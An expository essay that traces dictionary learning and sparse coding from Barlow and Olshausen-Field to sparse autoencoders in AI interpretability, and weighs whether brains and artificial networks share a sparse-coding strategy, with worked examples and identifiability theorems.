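# Dictionary learning as a shared framework for neuroscience and the interpretability of neural networks

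## What dictionary learning is and how two fields came to use it

Dictionary learning is a method for describing data as sums of a few patterns learned from the data. Given a large collection of data points, such as small patches of photographs, a computer looks for a set of patterns from which it can rebuild each point using only a handful. The set is called the dictionary, and each pattern in it is an atom. The method comes from statistics and signal processing, but two other fields have used it heavily. Neuroscientists adopted it in the 1990s to explain why nerve cells in the visual system respond as they do. Interpretability researchers, who study how artificial neural networks work internally, use it to find features in those networks that people can understand. Several authors now propose using it as a shared framework for both fields because they think brains and artificial networks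 represent things in much the same way. Whether they are right depends a good deal on the assumptions behind the mathematics.

### The equation and a small example

Write one data point as a list of m numbers, x. The dictionary is a table D with m rows and n columns, and each column is one atom. A third list, z, holds n weights, one per atom. Dictionary learning assumes that

x = Dz

or in words: multiply each atom by its weight, add up the results, and you have the data point. That alone is a weak assumption. The strong one is that at most k of the n weights differ from zero, with k small. A list z like this is a sparse code for x. Real data never fit exactly, so in practice the equation holds up to some noise.

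An example in the plane (m = 2) is small enough to draw. Let the dictionary hold three atoms of length one, 120 degrees apart, like the spokes of a three-spoked wheel:

d1 = (1, 0), d2 = (−1/2, √3/2), d3 = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The point x = (−1, √3) is 2·d2, so the code z = (0, 2, 0) describes it with a single atom. The three atoms sum to zero, so adding the same number to all three weights gives another code for the same point, such as (−2, 0, −2) or (1, 3, 1). A dictionary with more atoms than the data have dimensions (n greater than m) is overcomplete, and Chen, Donoho and Saunders (2001) point out in *Atomic Decomposition by Basis Pursuit* that descriptions in such a dictionary are never unique. Sparsity provides a way to choose among them, since (0, 2, 0) is the only code for this x with just one nonzero weight.

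A dictionary with more atoms than dimensions can capture structure that principal component analysis, the older standard tool, misses. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the next such direction at right angles to the first, and so on. It can therefore return at most as many directions as there are dimensions, which is two in the plane. Suppose the data lie along the three spokes, equally often on each and over the same range of distances. Dictionary learning with n = 3 can find the spokes, but principal component analysis cannot, because two perpendicular axes cannot follow three spokes. It cannot even single out a best pair of axes, since these data vary by the same amount in every direction.

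*Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (Olshausen and Field, 1996) raised a similar objection to using principal components on photographs. Principal components suit data that form a Gaussian cloud, where correlations between pairs of variables capture most of the structure. Pairwise correlations miss the lines and edges in natural scenes because these involve many pixels at once.

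In practice nobody hands over the dictionary or the codes, and the computer has to find both. It does so by minimising a cost, summed over all the data points:

‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared distance between the data point and its reconstruction. The second is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, multiplied by λ, which sets how important sparsity is relative to accuracy. All three codes above reconstruct x perfectly, but the penalty is 2λ for (0, 2, 0), 4λ for (−2, 0, −2) and 5λ for (1, 3, 1).

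Counting the nonzero weights would be a more direct penalty, but it makes the search much harder. *Adaptive time-frequency decompositions* (Davis, Mallat and Zhang, 1994) notes that finding the best description with the fewest atoms is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for every large dictionary. Penalizing absolute values makes the search for z much easier when D is given. It also pulls every weight towards zero. With λ = 0.2, the code that minimizes the objective for the example point is (0, 1.9, 0), whose nonzero weight is slightly too small. Another problem is that doubling the length of every atom would halve the weights and the penalty without changing the reconstruction. The usual remedy is to fix each atom's length at one.

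The search alternates between two steps. The first, sparse inference, keeps the dictionary fixed and finds a sparse code for each data point. The second keeps the codes fixed and adjusts the atoms to reduce the reconstruction error. K-means clustering similarly alternates between assigning each point to its nearest cluster centre and moving the centres. Aharon, Elad and colleagues, in *K-SVD*, describe clustering as the extreme case of sparse coding, in which each data point is represented by a single atom with weight one.

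### Neurons, activations and superposition

A neuron in a brain is a cell that signals with brief electrical impulses. A sensory neuron responds to some patterns of stimulation and not others, and the pattern that drives it is called its receptive field. An artificial neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, passes the sum through a simple function (often one that replaces negative numbers with zero), and outputs the resulting number, called its activation. Artificial networks arrange neurons in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from earlier ones. A layer of 128 neurons turns every input into a vector of 128 activations. The firing rates of 128 cells in a brain also form a vector of 128 numbers, so the equation applies to both.

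Interpretability researchers want to know which features of the input such a vector represents, where a feature is a property like "contains a dog". The simplest arrangement gives each feature its own neuron, but features can also share neurons, as in the three-atom example if the plane's two coordinates are the activations of two neurons and the atoms stand for "dog", "ball" and "car". The first neuron then outputs 1 for a dog and −1/2 for a ball or a car, and the second outputs 0 for a dog and separates balls from cars. The three features share two neurons by pointing in overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition.

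Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, give a formal definition in which the activations are a linear function of the features and at least some pairs of feature directions are not at right angles. To test linearity, they added an image network's vector for a picture of an elephant to its vector for a picture of a pink ball, and got roughly its vector for a picture of both. Adding the raw pixels of the two pictures gives only a blurry double exposure.

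Superposition would explain why many artificial neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated features. A layer may have more features to represent than it has neurons. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) trained small language models on strings of digits from an artificial machine with 100 states. The strings contained 686 combinations of a state and a following digit, but each layer they examined had only 128 neurons. They could see no pattern in the inputs that most strongly activated individual neurons. When they restricted the layers to a small number of entries from a large learned list, individual entries matched individual states and combinations.

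Neuroscientists use a related term, mixed selectivity, for a neuron that responds to combinations of several variables. Klindt and colleagues reasonably pair it with polysemanticity, but the two are not quite synonyms. The variables in mixed selectivity may belong together in the animal's task, whereas "polysemantic" suggests that the features are unrelated.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a dictionary and computes the code in one pass. Its first half computes the code z by multiplying x by a matrix W, adding a constant to each entry and replacing negative results with zero. Its second half multiplies z by D to reconstruct x. Training adjusts W, the constants and D together, so there is no separate search for each data point's code. In the example, if the rows of W are the three atoms and the constants are zero, the point (−1, √3) first gives (−1, 2, −1). Replacing the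 negatives with zero then gives (0, 2, 0), which is exactly the right code. This works because only one atom is active, and mixtures of atoms are harder to encode in a single pass.

### From Barlow to sparse autoencoders

The neuroscientific work goes back to Horace Barlow, a physiologist at Cambridge. In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages* (1961), Barlow asked what the relays along a sensory pathway are for. He devoted the most pages to the idea that they recode messages to remove redundancy while losing little information. If the aim is to use as few impulses as possible, the most common inputs should get the outputs with the fewest impulses. In Barlow's example of a relay with two input fibres and two output fibres, the most common of the four possible inputs should produce no impulses, and the rarest should make both output fibres fire.

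Barlow then noticed that the sensory cortex has vastly more cells than incoming fibres, and speculated that a very few cells, or even one, might represent everything an animal senses at any instant. He compared this to a writer evoking a complicated scene with a few words per second from a vocabulary of about 10,000. A brain could draw on a vocabulary of a million cells, each firing about once a day. The paper gives no equation for this idea, but it describes many units with few active at once, as in an overcomplete dictionary with a sparse code. By 1972 Barlow had made the idea one of the five "dogmas" in *Single Units and Sensation*, stating that sensory systems give as complete a representation as possible with the minimum number of active neurons.

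Barlow later took part of this back, writing in *Redundancy reduction revisited* (2001) that he had put too much weight on compression. The two human optic nerves carry about two million fibres, while the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive their signals, has around a billion neurons. Capacity grows between the optic nerves and the cortex, so redundancy must grow too. He still thought that a brain has to discover the statistical structure of its input, and now thought that good coding makes hidden structure explicit. An overcomplete sparse code fits this version of the argument better than the original, since it uses extra numbers to give recurring patterns their own units.

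Olshausen and Field, then at Cornell, turned the idea into a computation. They conjectured that any natural image can be described with only a few descriptors from a large set. To find such a set, they minimised a function like the one above, with x holding the pixels of 16-by-16 patches from ten photographs of the American northwest. After about 400,000 presentations of patches, the atoms resembled the receptive fields of simple cells, a class of neurons in the primary visual cortex. The dictionary had 192 atoms, fewer than the 256 pixels in each patch, although the method allowed for overcomplete dictionaries. They focused on the overcomplete case a year later, in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997).

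Engineers had meanwhile been working on the other half of the problem, which was how to compute good codes. They already had plenty of dictionaries, most famously wavelets, which are families of short waves at different positions and scales. The simplest method is matching pursuit, which Stéphane Mallat and Zhifeng Zhang introduced in 1993. IEEE's *Matching pursuit algorithms* explains that it picks the atom that best matches the signal, subtracts that atom's contribution, and repeats on whatever is left. On the example point it would pick d2 with weight 2 and stop. Basis pursuit, from Chen and colleagues, replaces the count of nonzero weights with the sum of their absolute values. Both methods take the dictionary as given. In *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing*, Mairal, Bach and Ponce (2014) single this out as what Olshausen and Field changed, by learning their dictionary from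 the data instead of using an off-the-shelf one as signal processing had.

The two lines of research met when engineers also began to learn dictionaries. K-SVD, from the mid-2000s, became one of the best-known algorithms for doing so. Aharon and colleagues restated Olshausen and Field's method in their own notation, as a rival procedure for the same task, and criticised it as slow. Each dictionary update in Olshausen and Field's method takes only a small step towards the best atoms for the current codes, whereas the method of optimal directions computes those atoms directly. K-SVD updates each atom together with the weights that use it. All three procedures are the same whether x is image data or recorded brain activity.

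Researchers next applied sparse codes to language. Programs for handling text commonly represent each word as a vector whose individual coordinates mean little to a human reader. Klindt and colleagues collect a decade of attempts to make the coordinates easier to understand by using sparse codes. In 2012 Murphy and colleagues tested how well people could make sense of the coordinates of sparse word vectors. Precision was 92%, compared with 46% for a standard dense method, but the sparse vectors were no better at predicting people's behaviour or their brain scans. Faruqui and colleagues reported a smaller improvement in 2015. Their annotators had to spot the word that did not belong in a list, and accuracy rose from 57% with the original vectors to 71% with the sparse ones.

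In 2021 Olshausen, by then at Berkeley's Redwood Center for Theoretical Neuroscience, helped bring the method to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) started from an earlier result for plain word vectors, which splits "apple" into 0.22 "mobile&IT", 0.16 "fruit", 0.11 "organism" and 0.09 "dessert", though the largest weight, 0.42, goes to "other". They then fitted one overcomplete dictionary to the activations of all the layers of BERT, a 12-layer language model. They used the 1996 equation with activations in place of pixels and required that no weight be negative.

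One of their atoms tracks the word "left". In the earliest layer, its weight is about the same whether "left" means "departed" or the opposite of "right". By layer 4, the weight is clearly higher for the verb, and a classifier using only this weight identifies the verb with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 96.5%. A version of BERT trained to label parts of speech scored 96.3%. This result is more a good illustration than a general test, because it covers one atom and one word, and the classifier needed labelled examples to set its threshold. Other atoms responded to longer patterns, such as runs of adjectives or a measurement followed by its conversion into another unit.

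Sparse autoencoders became the standard tool soon afterwards. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, studied superposition in toy networks. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues, also at Anthropic, used a sparse autoencoder to extract readable features from a small transformer, and in 2024 researchers applied the method to larger models. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) presents this progression from a hypothesis about networks to a toy test to a practical tool as a model of how a scientific instrument should develop. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces sparse autoencoders to decades of work on sparse coding, beginning with Olshausen and Field.

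The second account fits the dates better. Sparse autoencoders were in use on word vectors by 2017, according to Klindt and colleagues' table of earlier work, and the dictionary for BERT came out more than a year before the toy networks. The 2022 work added a reason to expect the method to succeed. If networks store features in superposition, then x = Dz describes how their activations arise, and there are real features for a fitted dictionary to recover.

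## The proposal of a common framework, and the two roles neurons play in it

Superposition gave researchers a reason to look for sparse codes inside artificial networks, and several of them have since extended this reasoning to brains. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) give the fullest statement in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, which appeared as a preprint in March 2025 and in *Nature Machine Intelligence* the next year. They propose three steps. Networks trained to classify their inputs come to represent the features behind those inputs linearly. Sparse coding then separates the features that share neurons. Finally, behavioural tests check whether people can interpret the results.

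In the preprint's model, the world has a long list of features, z, few of which are present in any one scene. An unknown process turns z into an image, and a network turns the image into a vector of activity, x. Both processes are nonlinear, but Klindt and colleagues argue that together they amount to multiplying z by a matrix, so that x = Dz. The network can be "biological or artificial", and they expect it to have fewer neurons than the world has features, even if it is the visual cortex. The theorem behind the linearity step is about artificial networks that have reached the best possible score on a classification task, so its extension to brains rests on analogy.

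The behavioural step needs its own assumption because nobody has a list of the true features to check against. Klindt and colleagues assume that a true feature is easier to interpret than any mixture of features. A neuron that responds to elephants makes more sense to people than one that responds to elephants and balls. The preprint also describes a case where the odd-one-out test used on word vectors fails. In "apple, orange, android", the intruder is "android" if the list is about fruit, but "orange" if it is about operating systems. For brains, I would add that a mouse may well rely on features that no person finds natural, and those would score badly however accurately a dictionary captured them.

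Demba Ba (2025) reached a similar position from recordings of animals. In *Mechanistic Interpretability*, written for Harvard's Kempner Institute, Ba calls interpretability "a challenge common to both artificial and biological intelligence". Neuroscientists increasingly study freely behaving animals, so they no longer control what drives the neurons and have to infer it from the data. A single neuron's activity often doesn't show what is driving it, because many neurons respond to several things at once. Ba's example is dopamine neurons, which encode both the value and the salience of a stimulus. Ba's group uses a type of sparse autoencoder to separate the two.

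Ba calls such neurons polysemantic, although "mixed selectivity" seems the better term for a neuron that encodes both value and salience. The difference matters for the analogy because combining two related variables in one neuron may be useful in itself, and need not result from having too few neurons to represent them separately.

Trenton Bricken, who led Anthropic's 2023 work on sparse autoencoders, makes the boldest version of the case. *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (Bricken, 2025), a Harvard doctoral thesis that includes that work as its last chapter, calls sparsity "a common thread connecting biological brains and artificial intelligence" and concludes that it is "a core computational strategy" behind the abilities of both. A familiar objection is that minds and machines may think differently, just as birds and planes fly differently. Bricken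 replies that birds and planes both have wings and depend on lift, thrust and drag, and that any intelligent system likewise has to extract a signal from noisy input, store what will be useful and find it again later. This is a fair reason to look for shared solutions, but it doesn't show that sparse dictionaries are one of them.

The people making these proposals know one another's work well, so their agreement shouldn't count as independent evidence. Ba sat on Bricken's thesis committee, and Olshausen collaborated with Bricken and commented on Klindt's preprint. The method has also been moving back towards neuroscience. In August 2024, Lindsey, Alleman and colleagues gave a keynote and a tutorial on sparse autoencoders, *Recent advances in interpretability of deep neural network models*, at a computational neuroscience conference. Participants trained a sparse autoencoder on a toy model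 whose true features they knew, then analysed others trained on small language models.

### Same mathematics, same tool, same strategy

The proposal combines claims of very different strength. The weakest is that the same mathematics applies to brains and artificial networks, which is true almost by construction because x can hold any list of numbers. The shared mathematics is useful, since an algorithm or theorem developed in one field carries over to the other. But it doesn't imply that brains and language models have much in common, since principal component analysis applies to both and also to share prices.

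A stronger, empirical claim is that the same tool yields readable features in both systems. Bricken's thesis predicts that sparse autoencoders will probably work on brain data, because the conditions that make superposition a good way for an artificial network to compress information probably hold in the brain as well. The prediction could come true even if brains and networks are not much alike. Ba compares the task to listening to an orchestra and working out which instruments are playing at each moment. A sparse decomposition might do that well too, but its success would be little evidence that orchestras resemble brains.

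Readable components also need not be the true ones. Ba asks whether the components such methods extract are the true ones, and notes that a person usually has to label them. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, have the same difficulty with the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Their training objective rewards accurate reconstruction and sparsity, which are only stand-ins for what they want, and they say they have no principled way to balance the two.

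The strongest claim is that brains and artificial networks both learn and represent the world using sparse dictionaries. On this view, the dictionary is part of how the system works and would exist even if nobody analysed the system. Bricken's conclusion comes close to this claim. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) is more cautious: it assumes that a sparse code captures the meaning of a network's activations, and suggests that this kind of compressibility "may be fundamental" to the success of both biological and artificial networks.

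Klindt and colleagues themselves raise a difficulty for the strongest claim. A sum of atoms doesn't record which features belong to the same object. Suppose a system has one atom each for "blue", "red", "triangle" and "square". A blue triangle beside a red square activates all four, and so does a red triangle beside a blue square, so the two scenes get the same vector. Adding an atom for every combination would fix this, but ten colours and ten shapes would then need 100 atoms instead of 20, and sizes and positions would multiply the number again. People easily tell the two scenes apart, so either brains have a very large dictionary or they use something besides sums of simple features.

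Another problem with Bricken's evidence is that the sparsity it describes is sometimes a property of neurons and sometimes a property of features. The thesis defines sparsity as only a small fraction of neurons being active at any time. That fits the earlier chapters, one of which finds that adding noise to the training data makes an artificial network's neurons inactive most of the time. It doesn't fit the chapter on language models, where the neurons' activity is dense and tangled, and an autoencoder extracts sparse features from it.

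### Neurons as the code and neurons as the data

The same ambiguity underlies the main formal objection to a common framework, which is that neural activity appears on different sides of the same equation in different studies. In Olshausen and Field's model of vision, x is an image and each entry of z is the activity of one neuron. In a sparse autoencoder study, x is the activity of the neurons, and z exists only in the researcher's analysis.

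Templeton and colleagues write in a footnote that dictionary learning began as a way "to model biological neurons themselves as the sparse factors" behind natural images. They instead treat neurons as the data and infer the sparse factors.

| | Olshausen and Field's model | A sparse autoencoder study |
|---|---|---|
| Data, x | Pixels of an image patch | Activations of a layer of neurons |
| One atom | A pattern of pixels | A pattern of activity across neurons |
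| Sparse code, z | Activity of the neurons | Output of an autoencoder added by the researcher |
| What one neuron should respond to | One recurring pattern | Possibly many unrelated features |

The problem is in the bottom row. In the earlier example of three atoms in the plane, if three neurons hold the code z = (0, 2, 0), only one is active, and anyone who knows the atoms can identify the scene from that neuron alone. If two neurons hold x = (−1, √3), both are active and neither is very informative alone. Recordings from real neurons should look quite different in the two cases.

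The success of the 1996 model is therefore, if anything, evidence against the idea that a sparse autoencoder would find many hidden features in the visual cortex, because it suggests that the cortex has already separated them. Conversely, the 1996 model poorly describes any biological neuron that turns out to be polysemantic. These two bodies of evidence can't simply be combined in support of the strongest claim, because they favor opposite views of what a neuron is.

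Changing the role of the neurons also changes what counts as success. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a dictionary fitted to activations not only reconstructs the data but also serves as an estimate of an unknown representation inside a trained model. Olshausen and Field could compare their atoms with receptive fields that physiologists had measured in animals, but researchers who fit a dictionary to a language model have no such independent measurements of its features.

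The objection is to the claim of a shared strategy. It doesn't affect the shared mathematics, and it doesn't rule out the shared tool, since Ba's group treats recorded neurons as data in the same way that Templeton and colleagues treat artificial ones. Klindt and colleagues partly concede the objection in discussing the old dispute over whether single neurons or whole populations carry meaning. They note that population codes are common in motor control but seem rarer in visual areas, and suggest that the brain may balance the two kinds of code. That leaves open how a sparse code in one area and a mixed code in another could belong to the same system.

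### A model in which neurons play both roles

In *Deciphering subsampled data*, Isely, Hillar and Sommer (2010) asked how one brain area can interpret signals from another without information about how the wiring between them sampled those signals. They started from the anatomical observation that the fibres connecting two areas are often far fewer than the neurons in either. Genes guide these fibres only roughly, so the exact connections are unlikely to follow a plan.

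To see how their solution works with the three atoms, suppose an area has three neurons and two outgoing fibres. The two numbers in each neuron's atom are the weights with which it drives the fibres. When the neurons hold the code (0, 2, 0), the fibres carry (−1, √3), where a negative number means activity below some baseline. The receiving area gets only these pairs, but over many signals they fall along three spokes, and dictionary learning can find the spokes and give each one its own neuron. When (−1, √3) arrives, one of the receiving neurons then responds with 2 and the other two stay silent. The receiving area has restored the code, though perhaps with its neurons in a different order.

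In general the sending area's activity x need not be sparse, so long as x = Dz for some sparse z. The fibres carry y = Φx, where Φ is a random matrix with fewer rows than columns. Substituting for x gives

y = (ΦD)z

so the fibre signals have the same sparse code as the original activity, in a dictionary whose atoms are squashed versions of the old ones. The receiving area fits a dictionary Θ and a code b to the fibre signals by minimising the usual cost. If learning succeeds, Θ matches ΦD and b matches z, up to the order and scale of the entries.

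This resembles compressed sensing, an engineering method for recovering a sparse vector from fewer measurements than it has entries. In compressed sensing the engineer knows both Φ and D, but the receiving area knows neither, so it can't reconstruct x. Isely and colleagues argue that it doesn't have to, because a brain area needs only a usable representation of the signal. They left the exact conditions for later work, and Hillar and Sommer took them up in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011).

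Their simulations used artificial image patches of 16 by 16 pixels. They built each patch from eight atoms of a known dictionary, then compressed its 256 values to 128 with a random matrix. The learning circuit received only the 128 values. To find out what it had learned, they gave it compressed versions of 10,000 patches and correlated its responses with the originals, much as a physiologist measures receptive fields. The correlations let them turn codes back into images, which they tried on 1,000 test patches.

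They did this with three dictionaries: single pixels, cosine waves, and edge-like patterns learned from photographs. The reconstructions had signal-to-noise ratios of 34, 47 and 36 decibels respectively. At 34 decibels the squared error is about 1/2,500 of the squared signal, and at 47 it is about 1/50,000. With the cosine waves, 95.4% of the codes contained exactly the eight atoms used to make the patch, and dropping very small weights raised this to 100%.

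The single-pixel case is the most relevant to the objection. Its 256 sending units form a sparse code, with eight active at a time. The activity is sparse before the bottleneck, dense inside it and sparse again afterwards. Recordings from the units at either end would therefore fit Olshausen and Field's account, while recordings from the fibres would need a sparse autoencoder.

Learning the dictionary from compressed data can work less well than knowing it beforehand. On noiseless patches, ordinary compressed sensing with the true dictionary reached 308 decibels, limited only by the computer's arithmetic. With some noise, the two methods performed almost equally over a wide range of noise levels, and knowing the dictionary helped again only when the noise was very strong.

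Real photographs are a harder test because no dictionary describes them exactly with a few atoms. The circuit still developed receptive fields like those of simple cells. Its reconstructions were slightly better than those from compressed sensing with a dictionary learned from unsqueezed photographs, although Isely and colleagues suspect that the difference came from their choice of λ. The circuit worked with more or fewer neurons than the original signal had dimensions, and did better with more. Isely and colleagues also connected three areas in a chain, with each sending a squeezed version of its code to the next, and edge-like receptive fields appeared in all three. They call this chain "vacuous" as a model of computation, since it only passes the same signal along.

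Coulter, Hillar and colleagues (2009) describe an earlier version of the model in *Adaptive compressed sensing*. They compressed patches of 144 pixels into 60 values and had 432 neurons learn a code for them. A second area received 60 mixtures of those neurons' activity and learned a code with another 432 neurons. Receptive fields were smooth in both areas, although the incoming weights looked like noise. The paper proves that in an ordinary sparse coding network, a neuron's receptive field has the same shape as its incoming weights. In their model it almost never does, because connections among the receiving neurons also shape it. The reconstructions were worse than those of ordinary sparse coding, which has access to every pixel.

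It is unclear how much of this happens in a real brain. Isely and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers rerouted fibres from the eyes of newborn animals to the auditory thalamus, a relay on the way to the auditory cortex. Cells in the auditory cortex then responded to visual stimuli much as cells in the visual cortex do. The model can explain this, but so can any theory in which the cortex learns from whatever input it gets. A more useful prediction is that neurons with long-range fibres should fire less sparsely than neurons with only local connections. If so, each of the two pictures of the neuron would be correct for one of these kinds of cell.

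The model also depends on mixing, meaning that each projection neuron in the sending area must add up the activity of many local neurons, with varied weights. A nerve fibre carries the output of only one neuron, so if the fibres simply relayed half of the cells in the single-pixel case, the activity of the other half would be lost and learning could not recover it. Coulter and colleagues cite anatomical evidence that only a fraction of the neurons in a cortical area send fibres to any given target, which supports the bottleneck but not the mixing.

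Transformers have a roughly similar shape, since they alternate between a narrower shared vector, the residual stream, and wider layers that read from it and write back to it. Bricken's thesis studies a wide layer of 512 neurons and fits dictionaries of 4,096 or more atoms to it, many of them interpretable. If those atoms are real features, even the wide layer has too few neurons to give each feature its own, so it is not where the network unpacks its code. The brain model needs a population of cells that physically holds the sparse code, but in this transformer researchers have found such a code only in the autoencoder they added.

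## What the theorems guarantee

The chain of brain areas and the sparse autoencoder both rely on the fact that a short list of numbers can determine a much longer one if nearly all the entries of the longer one are zero. Mathematicians have worked out fairly precisely when this holds, but their results assume that x = Dz. Newer theorems are meant to explain why a network's activity should have that form, but they require stronger assumptions, some of which don't fit the case that interests researchers most.

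### Recovering a code when the dictionary is known

Compressed sensing, which Candès, Tao, Donoho and others developed in the mid-2000s, recovers the code z when D is already known. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) restates the central result that, with a suitable dictionary, m needs to be only on the order of k·log(n/k) for basis pursuit to recover exactly every z with at most k nonzero entries. Many kinds of random dictionary are suitable with very high probability.

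If there are a million features (n) and 50 are active at a time (k), the natural logarithm of n/k is about 9.9, so k·log(n/k) is about 495 dimensions. The theorem multiplies this by an unspecified constant, so the real requirement may be a few times larger, but still far below a million. With still only 50 active at a time, ten times as many features would raise the 495 to only about 610, whereas doubling the number active at once among the original million would raise it to about 921.

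The logarithm comes from counting the possible choices of features. There are about 3 × 10²³⁵ ways to choose 50 features from a million, so it takes about 782 bits to specify one choice. The measurements have to carry at least that much information, and the number of bits grows roughly as k·log(n/k).

Klindt and colleagues apply the bound to neural activity and plot it, also without the constant, for the vector lengths of several real models. Without the constant, the formula implies that a vector of 4,096 numbers could hold a million features with about 545 active at once. That makes superposition plausible, but it doesn't show that any particular network meets the condition, because counting a network's active features requires a list of its features.

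### Spark, and why three atoms can fail

Having enough dimensions doesn't help if the atoms are badly arranged. The relevant property is the dictionary's spark, the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent. Atoms are linearly dependent if some weighted sum of them, with at least one nonzero weight, is zero. In the three-atom example, no two atoms lie on the same line, so no pair is dependent, but the three atoms together sum to zero, so the spark is 3.

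Codes with at most k nonzero weights are unique exactly when the spark is greater than 2k. To see why this condition is sufficient, suppose two different codes of this kind gave the same x. They would differ in at most 2k weights, and the atoms weighted by those differences would sum to zero, so the spark would be 2k or less.

With k = 1 the three atoms pass the test, since 3 is greater than 2, and single-atom codes are unique. With k = 2 they fail. The point (−1, 0), for example, equals both −d1 and d2 + d3. If the atoms stand for "dog", "ball" and "car", a scene with a ball and a car produces the same activity as a scene with minus one dog. Basis pursuit would return minus one dog, because its weights have the smaller sum of absolute values. Every point in the plane is a combination of any two of the three atoms, so almost every point has three different two-atom codes.

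Forbidding negative weights removes the ambiguity. The three atoms divide the plane into three wedges, and the two atoms bordering a wedge are the only pair that can produce the points inside it with positive weights. When all three atoms are active, codes are ambiguous again. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, where the same vectors stand for red, green and blue, a dark red gets the same vector as a salmon pink. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out the extreme case, in which a scene with all three features equally active produces the zero vector, just as an empty scene does, so no decoder can tell the two scenes apart.

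Requiring weights to be nonnegative suits features that are either present or absent, and sparse autoencoders already impose this requirement. It would be wrong for a variable with two natural directions, such as motion to the left or right, unless each direction counts as a separate feature.

A large spark is easy to get in higher dimensions. Any m + 1 vectors in m dimensions are dependent, so the spark can't exceed m + 1, and atoms pointing in random directions almost always reach this maximum. Codes with 50 active features would therefore be unique in only 100 dimensions, well below the 495 of the earlier calculation. But uniqueness doesn't provide a practical way to find the code. In the worst case, finding it would require trying all of the roughly 10²³⁵ combinations, and slight noise could lead to the wrong choice. A method that works in reasonable time needs the extra dimensions.

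### When nobody knows the dictionary

Neither the receiving area in the brain model nor a researcher studying a language model has access to D. Hillar and Sommer address this case in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2015). They assume that every data point is exactly Dz, that each z has at most k nonzero entries, that the spark of D exceeds 2k, and that the data include enough varied examples of every combination of k atoms. They prove that if a learning algorithm then finds a dictionary with n atoms that reproduces all the data exactly, using at most k atoms per point, it must be the original dictionary, apart from the order and scale of its atoms.

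This property, that the data determine the hidden variables up to stated ambiguities, is called identifiability. Here, any algorithm that fits the data perfectly with sparse enough codes recovers the hidden variables up to those ambiguities. Unlike an earlier theorem, this result doesn't require the learned dictionary to meet the spark condition in advance.

The proof is easy to follow when k = 1. Every data point in the three-atom example then lies on one of the three spokes. If the data include a point on each spoke, a rival dictionary with three atoms must have one along each. For larger k, the points that share a set of atoms fill out a flat surface, and the rival dictionary must reproduce all of these surfaces. The intersection of two surfaces isolates the atoms they share. In three or more dimensions, for example, the plane through d1 and d2 meets the plane through d1 and d3 only along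 the line of d1, if the three atoms are independent.

Hillar and Sommer's random construction needs a great many examples. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k atoms from n, it needs k + 1 examples of each choice, or (k + 1)·C(n, k) in total. The single-pixel simulation by Isely and colleagues had 256 units with eight active, so the total would be about 3.7 quadrillion patches. For a million features with 50 active, it would exceed 10²³⁷. These numbers are sufficient but probably far more than necessary, since computer experiments succeed with much less data. Still, nobody has had a data set of the kind the theorem describes for a large network, so the theorem shows that recovery is possible in principle but doesn't establish that any particular dictionary is correct.

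Hillar and Sommer also leave open whether a learning algorithm will ever reach the perfect fit. The cost function has many local minima, and the theorem doesn't cover a dictionary stuck in one of them. They expected a version of the theorem to hold with noise but didn't prove it in this paper. These gaps matter in practice because real dictionaries never fit exactly, and because the survey of feature superposition collects results in which even the best possible sparse autoencoder fails to recover the true features.

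### What a single weighted sum can read

Basis pursuit solves an optimisation problem for each x. A neuron in the next layer can't do that, because it works from a single weighted sum. Garg and colleagues therefore split the usual idea of linear features into two claims. Linear representation means that x = Dz. Linear accessibility means that each feature has a probe, a fixed list of weights that gives a weighted sum of x's entries close to the feature's value on every input. Interpretability researchers have often treated the two claims as the same.

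The difference comes from interference. If a probe for "dog" uses the atom d1, then when a ball and a car are both present, each contributes −1/2, and the probe reads −1 when it should read 0. In general, every active feature adds its weight multiplied by the overlap between its atom and the probe. To keep the total error below ε with k features active, it is enough to keep every overlap below ε/k. Random directions in m dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√m, so this requires on the order of k²·log(n)/ε² dimensions.

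Garg and colleagues prove that no other arrangement can do much better. If there are too few dimensions, every large enough group of features contains a pair that interfere. Some probe must then respond to at least 2k features other than its own, where k is the number of active features. At least k of those push its reading in the same direction, and the probe fails on an input where exactly those k features are active. A linear decoder therefore needs a width of at least order k²·log(n/k)/log k, which is nearly quadratic in k, whereas the width for sparse optimisation is linear in k, up to a logarithm.

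The constants can be so large that they leave barely any superposition. With a million features and 50 active, the random construction in their proof would use about 550,000 dimensions, even allowing errors of up to 0.5 in feature values between −1 and 1. Their lower limit assumes that k is very small relative to n and doesn't strictly cover this example, so a better arrangement might need far fewer dimensions. Adding a threshold and an activation function to the probe, as in an artificial neuron, doesn't help much, because a similar limit applies to neurons that only have to indicate whether a feature is on or off.

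The results above cover the worst case, in which one set of probes must work for every possible combination of active features. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) shows that for any fixed combination, on the order of k·log n dimensions suffice with high probability. Intuitively, interference from different features usually has different signs and partly cancels, so k small errors add up to about √k times one of them instead of k times. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* finds a similar gap for a decoder that computes the overlaps of x with all the atoms, subtracts a threshold and sets negative results to zero. If the decoder only has to identify which on-off features are active, it can handle on the order of √m active features in the worst case, but m/log n when the combination is random. With 4,096 dimensions and a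 million features, these limits are 64 and about 296, ignoring constant factors.

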